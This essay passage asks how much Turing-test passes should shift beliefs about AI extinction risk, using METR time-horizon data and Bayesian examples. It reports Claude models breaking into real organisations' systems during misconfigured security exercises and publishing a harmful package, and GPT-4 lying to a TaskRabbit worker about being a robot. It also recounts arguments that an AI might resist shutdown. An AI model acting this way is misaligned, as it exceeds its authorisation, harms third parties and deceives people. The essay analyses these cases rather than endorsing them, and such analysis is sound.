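On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of the report's title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In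 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already thought this prediction was much too conservative.

The exact horizons are uncertain. Few tasks are very long, and METR often has to estimate how much time a person would need for those. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally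 doesn't change the trend.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

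### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that software can usually check. The November update added some that need judgement, including designing a new test of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the models' designs useful. Even so, METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above the bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

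The companies' own records also show agents doing worse on everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks that its agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an agent's horizon on this work were a full week, it should complete far more than half of the four-hour tasks. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated an 80% horizon on real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

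These results limit what we can infer about danger from the time horizon, since taking power from people who resist is messy and has no set answers to check against. The abilities are still not negligible. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people still decide which ideas to pursue.

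### Security exercises that reached the real internet

A Turing-test judge can't find out what a system would do if left alone for a week. Anthropic gives part of the answer in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises incorrectly and the connection was live. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

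In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on a public software library. It first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an address. When that failed, it found a free email service that the library had not blocked. It then published a harmful package, which 15 outside systems installed. This is planning in the full sense, including changing the approach when the first one failed.

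The incident is also a small real example of instrumental convergence, because the model sought money and access only as a means to another end. But Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise, and no attempt to hide what the model had done. The model was also under instructions to attack a target, and it ran without the safeguards that the public versions have. The incident shows that an agent can do unauthorised harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, but this falls short of a machine having ambitions of its own.

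The harm didn't depend on anyone mistaking a machine for a person in conversation. The 15 systems installed the package without any conversation with its author. The outcome would have been the same however stiffly Claude Mythos 5 wrote.

### What the chat models of 2023 were good for

In early 2023, ChatGPT couldn't carry out a long plan. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version, solved none of Corrêa's 360 problems. But this line of research led to more than better talkers, because developers built today's agents by training and equipping successors to those models.

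Chat models could be turned into agents because they could use language. An agent has to understand a request in ordinary words, read the description of a tool it has never used, and make sense of error messages, such as one about a missing date of birth. A chess engine plans far better than GPT-3.5, but putting it in a loop with a booking tool would achieve nothing, since it can't read the request. A chat model could already read the request and suggest a reasonable first step. That gave reinforcement learning something to reward, which it wouldn't have had with a system that never completed a task.

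So conversation was evidence about what developers might build next, because it showed the range of what the models could understand and write. Anyone could see that range while knowing they were talking to a machine. Passing for human was a much poorer guide. In Zhang's experiments, BlenderBot imitated people somewhat better than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but it was ChatGPT's successors that became capable agents.

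## How Turing-test headlines were used, and how far they should have moved anyone

News outlets report that a chatbot has passed the Turing test, but seldom that one can read an error message. Reports of a pass spread widely in 2014, 2025 and 2026, and between those years some well-known researchers said that machines had already passed. Some people took the news as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Others replied that it only showed how easily people are fooled, and several of them dismissed the danger altogether.

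### Eugene Goostman

The chatbot in the 2014 reports was Eugene Goostman, which convinced 33% of its judges that it was human after five minutes of questions. It posed as a 13-year-old from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse odd English and gaps in knowledge.

In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his exchange with an online version of the program. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and the program replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. He asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Two questions later, he asked how many legs an ant has and got an identical answer. A bored boy might dodge such questions, but he wouldn't answer both in the same words. Aaronson quotes Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, as saying there was "No scientific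 breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

The AI researcher Kevin Korb, writing in The Conversation that week, also thought the result meant little, since ELIZA had fooled people long before. He agreed with Searle that humanlike intelligence has to engage with the real world, which the test doesn't check. Yet he thought passing a *genuine* Turing test would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow explosively. He drew on the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine with general intelligence could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could do so again. Korb expected a long wait, guessing 500 years for a software project on the scale of modelling a human brain.

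The argument assumes that only a machine with general intelligence could pass a genuine test. That was reasonable in 2014, when the known alternative was a stock of evasive replies that failed when someone asked about camels. Learning from an enormous amount of human writing then gave language models another way to pass. GPT-4.5 passed in San Diego, and no singularity followed. Korb could fairly reply that a few minutes with students and paid volunteers is not a genuine test, but he would then need to say how hard a genuine test has to be.

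### Bengio in April and July 2023

In April 2023 Yoshua Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed an open letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the likely danger was what people would do with such tools, out of malice or because they didn't understand the consequences. For example, they could use a system that can pass for a person to spread political disinformation. He wrote that the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, "which would be technically wrong", and threaten humanity. Someone who saw only the title, however, might think that passing the test made these systems a threat to humanity.

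Bengio also said that AI had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He acknowledged that somebody might develop dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future, but said such longer-term risks were hard to predict.

By July, Bengio was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had reached Turing's milestone, since the current ChatGPT could feel human to many people. He used to think human-level AI was a few decades to a century away, and now thought it was a few years to a couple of decades away. He added that nobody had reached it yet, and that some aspects of reasoning were still missing.

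Bengio also described in his testimony how people might lose control of an AI, an argument that doesn't use the Turing test. Much of it matches Russell's and Omohundro's reasoning that people can't specify a goal completely and that a system with a goal might resist being turned off. He added that people can easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts on the internet, as they had with AutoGPT, an early agent loop.

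Bengio then asked senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He asked whether they could be sure it wouldn't copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to do things for it. He listed four factors behind major harm: who has access to the system, whether its goals match people's, how well it understands the world and makes plans, and how much it can affect. Passing for human isn't on the list, though the last factor includes influencing people.

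His argument changed a good deal between April and July, but he used the Turing test in much the same way. In April he took passing the test as a sign of fast progress and a means of deception. In July he again took it as a sign of fast progress, but he based his new worry about losing control on other premises.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, used the test in much the same way in November 2024. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk in which he said that AI had "arguably" already passed it. He was answering people who thought artificial general intelligence was still decades away, and pointed out that most experts had recently said the same about mastering language. He made a separate claim that machines smarter than people would take control, which a chatbot's passing the test did not support.

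### How the press reported the San Diego games

The San Diego experiment made the news twice, as a preprint in 2025 and as a journal article in 2026. Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* called the preprint a milestone but added that winning the game does not indicate humanlike intelligence. It also warned that people could use such systems to manipulate others. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* said the result sounded significant and asked in what way it was.

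Bradley's June 2026 headline was *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*. This is true of GPT-4.5 in a narrow sense, because the human wins whenever the machine loses, and the people it played against won only 27% of their games. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) found the development troubling because of deception, and quoted Cameron Jones, who ran the experiment, calling the test a "game about lying for the models". Third Way's policy memo, *AI Passed the Turing Test*, discussed mental health and education.

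Most of this is sensible. The experiment measured deception, and a headline about that gives people a good reason to be careful about who they are talking to online.

Other writers connected passing more directly with fear. In August 2026, Air Mail described the moment when people can't tell a machine from a person as "a breakthrough that has inspired a lot of fear", and then introduced Stuart Russell's warnings about machines with badly specified objectives. Russell had been giving these warnings since the 1990s. Chatbots brought them a larger audience, but their merit doesn't depend on whether any machine has passed for human.

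Accepting even the boldest claims about intelligence doesn't settle what a machine will pursue. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, described by Erika Johnson in a University of California news release, four San Diego scholars argue that language models already have artificial general intelligence. They set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is Turing-test conversation, the next includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They say that models have reached the first two. They treat growing autonomy as a separate matter that makes responsible design urgent but doesn't make a system more intelligent.

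According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an account by the Cambridge research centre CHIA of an article in *Science*, researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human likeness still influences debates about general intelligence and superintelligence.

### HAL and the talking machine

Fiction had linked talking machines with danger long before. Gonçalves recounts that in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL "could pass the Turing test with ease", and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky advised on the screenplay. According to Impett in *Prometheus Wired*, Good, whose argument Korb borrowed, also advised the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, on HAL. Bengio mentioned the film to the Senate when he explained why a machine might resist being switched off.

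HAL is both conversational and dangerous, which makes the two easy to confuse. But the novel calls HAL the brain and nervous system of the ship. The crew are in danger because HAL has a mission and controls the equipment that keeps them alive, and a silent computer with the same mission and controls could kill them too. Fiction can also make people less worried. Air Mail suggests that Hollywood may have lulled people into thinking runaway machines are only science fiction.

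### The imitation argument against extinction

Several skeptics have used the ELIZA effect, or something very close to it, to dismiss the risk of extinction. In a November 2023 thread, Bender called it "unscientific nonsense" to see text-producing machines as signs of a coming AGI that will become conscious and turn on humanity. She added that if the machines' output seems to make sense, it is because readers make sense of it. This is close to Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA, and she makes the same point in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?*.

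Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason". They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions with stock phrases, and call the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a fantasy. Horgan reports in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that Bender and Hanna's book treats doom scenarios as a clever form of hype, because a product that could kill everyone must be very powerful.

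The most explicit example is an essay in The Wire Science, which holds that chatbots are no closer to thinking for themselves than they were in the 1960s. According to the essay, there is "zero chance" of a current chatbot rebelling, because all it does is turn prompts into probabilities and probabilities into words. The essay compares belief in machine intelligence with the excitement over a chess-playing automaton built in 1770, which toured the world and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin before the public learned that a person was hiding inside.

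The comparison to the Mechanical Turk works against the argument. Spectators were wrong about who was choosing the chess moves, but the moves were good enough to beat Napoleon. Someone who exposes an illusion about a machine's mind still has to find out what the machine can do.

Later evidence counts against the claims about ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on planning problems are hard to reconcile with the comparison to a Magic 8 Ball. The Wire Science essay also says that no AI could harm us unless we explicitly gave it the opportunity. But in security exercises that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models got into real organisations' systems because somebody had misconfigured a network and unintentionally given them the opportunity.

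Bender is more convincing when she asks for better evidence. She complained that news reports in 2023 repeated an unsupported anonymous claim about a "threat to humanity", and that OpenAI published results without saying what went into its tests. Her description of the opposing view is less fair, because neither Carlsmith's argument nor Omohundro's involves a machine suddenly becoming conscious.

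The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more limited case. In *The New Yorker* in 2014, he wrote that Goostman's success was "not the advent of SkyNet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but a sign of how easily people can be fooled. He repeated the point about GPT-4.5 in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, subtitled "Don't panic". He also writes there that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when the model had no persona, which is true of GPT-4o, by a narrow margin, but not of GPT-4.5. This error doesn't undermine his main conclusion that fooling people for a few minutes is not a measure of intelligence.

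Some skeptics make arguments that don't rely on imitation. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, argued that the worry was about artificial general intelligence and that language models "are just not AGI". Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* objected that nobody had given a plausible account of how such a machine could kill everyone. It rejected the usual scenarios, such as artificial bacteria that fill the atmosphere, as unconvincing, and argued that appeals to technology beyond our understanding made discussion pointless. Both pieces dispute particular steps in the catastrophe argument, so better evidence about those steps could answer or strengthen their objections, but evidence about whether people imagine minds behind text could not.

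### Putting numbers on it

A simple calculation can show how much a passed test should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to H, the hypothesis that systems able to pursue long-range goals against human resistance will soon exist. The probabilities in this calculation are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit what this person knows, and H is true in 100 of them and false in 900. Suppose also that a machine passes the Turing test in 90% of the worlds where H is true and in 60% of the worlds where it is false. The second figure is high because a model can learn to sound human from human writing, whether or not anyone is close to building a machine that pursues goals against resistance. A machine then passes in 90 + 540 = 630 worlds, and H is true in 90 of those. Someone who hears that a machine has passed should therefore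 raise the probability of H from 10% to about 14%.

The *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer more quickly. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if H is true) / P(observation if H is false)

odds of H afterwards = odds of H before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

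| Observation | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the Turing test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| AI agents complete day-long tasks on their own | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| Judges are easy to fool | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 10% |

Completing the day-long tasks is stronger evidence for H because, on these numbers, it would be unlikely if H were false. To complete them, an agent has to keep working toward a goal for hours and recover from its own mistakes. It would need both abilities to pursue a goal against resistance.

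People were credulous about ELIZA in the 1960s, and they would be just as credulous whether or not powerful goal-directed machines were about to arrive. The gullibility of judges therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for or against H.

The ELIZA effect does change how much to learn from a pass. If judges are so easy to fool that some machine would pass 90% of the time even if H were false, the ratio for a pass falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and someone who had gone from 10% to 14% should go back to 10%. The Wire Science essay seems to go to zero, which is too low, because the ELIZA effect can cancel the evidence a pass seemed to provide but can't make the pass evidence of safety.

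### Changing the inputs

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, so two people who agree on what a headline shows can still arrive at very different probabilities of extinction. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 1.5% after a Turing-test pass and 7.5% after the day-long tasks, while someone who began at 50% would reach 60% and 89%.

The probability of a pass if H is false makes the biggest difference to what a pass is worth:

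| Probability of a pass if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | H after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% |

Korb's view in 2014 was close to the bottom row. If hardly anything short of general intelligence could pass, a pass would be very strong evidence. He may have been wrong to overlook how a machine might pass by learning from text, but anyone who had watched only Goostman could have overlooked it too.

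The ratio of 8 for day-long tasks can also be challenged. Much of the evidence comes from programming tasks with answers that software can check, and nobody is trying to stop the agent from finishing them. A skeptic might say that such agents would have a 40% chance of appearing even if H were false, which would cut the ratio to 2 and the final probability to 18%. The disagreement would then be about how much harder a task becomes when people resist, which is worth studying.

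A pass could be strong evidence if imitation were unlikely to explain it, as with a machine that had never learned from human writing. Gonçalves points out that Turing hoped for "child machines" that would learn from experience as children do, and pick up the ability to deceive along the way. Such a machine would have had to work out for itself what people expect and how to satisfy them. Imitation would also be a less likely explanation if a machine passed after an hour with a determined expert who changed the plan halfway through.

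It would matter even more if a system decided to pass for human as a step towards something else. In the San Diego games, passing was the task. But in an earlier OpenAI test, which Bender quotes to criticise, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

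Here the deception served another goal, which is closer to what risk theorists worry about. The example is still weak evidence, partly for the reason Bender gives. The published account did not describe the model's instructions, so readers couldn't tell how much of the idea was its own. A model doing the same over several days, with no hint from anyone and against a worker trained to spot deception, would be much less likely if H were false.

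Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in 2023 based on the same thinking. According to Fortune (2023), it would measure an AI's ability to set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks, because "we also care about what it can do". Fortune adds that machines took 64 years to pass the original test, a figure that treats Goostman's 33% in 2014 as a pass. Suleyman's test would probably have a much higher likelihood ratio than Turing's, but it would not show whether a machine wanted anything its user had not asked for.

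A failed Turing test can also be informative. On the original numbers, a failure has a probability of 0.1 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the probability of H from 10% to about 3%. A failure would be stronger evidence than a pass, because a machine would very likely pass if H were true.

That may overstate the link between danger and humanlike chat. A machine could be excellent at strategy and still write stiff, impersonal prose. If the probability of a pass when H is true is only 0.7, a failure lowers the probability of H to about 8% and a pass raises it to about 11%, so neither result should change anyone's estimate much.

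The reason for a failure also matters, since a capable model can fail the test by knowing too much or by lacking a persona prompt. Goostman failed because it couldn't compare a shoebox with a mountain, which is good evidence that it wasn't going to outwit anyone. But H is about what *any* developer will soon build, and people could learn very little about that from one hobby chatbot's mistakes. A failure would be strong evidence against H if the leading developers had tried hard to make their best systems pass and the systems still couldn't follow what people meant.

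### When better measurements exist

The ratios for the two pieces of evidence in the first table should be multiplied only if the two observations are independent once we know whether H is true. They probably aren't, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both conversation and long tasks. Multiplying the ratios would give 1.5 × 8 = 12 and raise the probability of H from 10% to 57%, but that would count some of the same ability twice.

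In the extreme case, the direct measurement *screens off* the chat result. This means that once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about H. If M stands for "agents complete day-long tasks", the condition is

P(pass if M and H are true) = P(pass if M is true and H is false)

The same 1,000 worlds can satisfy this condition. Agents complete day-long tasks in 80 of the 100 worlds where H is true and 90 of the 900 where H is false, so the probability of H is 47% given that agents complete the tasks. Suppose that whether a machine passes depends only on M, with a probability of 98.6% if agents can do such tasks and 55.7% if they can't. These figures preserve the original pass rates of 90% when H is true and 60% when H is false, so a pass on its own still raises the probability of H to 14%. But among the 170 worlds where agents complete the tasks, a machine passes in about 79 where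 H is true and 89 where H is false. The probability of H is therefore 79 in 168, or 47%, the same as before the pass was considered.

If one of the two sisters explains by telephone how she would get to Lisbon during the strike, her explanation is some evidence that she could make the journey. Once she arrives at the church, her arrival shows that she could, and we no longer need the call as evidence.

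A direct measurement rarely screens off a Turing-test pass completely. Chat tests something about deception that a programming task may not, and deceiving people would help a machine that was working against them. If a pass still had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 after the direct measurement, the probability of H would rise from 47% to 49%. Testing whether a model could persuade a trained employee to reveal a password would measure that ability better, and would remove most of this two-point increase.

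The same reasoning applies to skeptics. If somebody showed that the San Diego judges were careless and that the model passed mostly because of its persona prompt, that would be a good criticism of the Turing test. But it wouldn't affect what researchers learned by giving agents long tasks or by changing o3's beliefs about its grader.

### Pace and danger

Bengio and Tegmark mostly used the Turing test as evidence about how fast AI was moving, and a pass can deserve more weight for that purpose. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years. Suppose they also thought a machine had a 30% chance of passing the test by 2025 if human-level AI was going to arrive in that time, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. A pass would be six times as likely in the first case, so it would raise their 20% to 60%. Bengio's 2023 revision was of this kind, and it was reasonable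 for anyone who had expected fluent conversation to come late.

A surprising pass isn't necessarily strong evidence that human-level AI is close, though. Suppose the person had given a pass a 3% chance if human-level AI was close and a 2% chance otherwise. A pass would have astonished them, but it should have multiplied their odds that human-level AI was close by only 1.5. It might have shown them that conversation was easier than they thought, without showing that AI would soon match humans at everything else.

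Pace and danger come together in a simple product:

chance of catastrophe soon = chance that such systems exist soon × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose the second factor is 20%. With H at 10%, the product is 2%. If a pass raises H to 14%, the product rises to about 3%, but the second factor stays the same. That factor depends on what goals the systems have and how well people can contain them, and people can't learn either from chatting with a model that poses as a slangy student.

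Bengio told the Senate that human-level AI within five years would be particularly worrying, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare. If so, faster progress also indirectly raises the second factor, the chance of a catastrophe once the systems exist. Raising it from 20% to 25% would bring the product to about 3.6%. That is a reason to start preparing sooner, whether or not the chatbot that passed had goals of its own.

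People should also shorten their forecasts only once for the same surprise. Bengio had already taken ChatGPT's humanlike conversation into account in July 2023, and Tegmark said in 2024 that machines had arguably passed the Turing test. The 2025 preprint added a proper experiment, which should have moved people who doubted the informal claims. The June 2026 headlines mostly reported the same set of games, played by a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Only the 15-minute experiment with GPT-5 was new. By then researchers had been measuring agents on long tasks for more than a year, and the headlines gave anyone who had followed those measurements almost no reason to change their mind about extinction.
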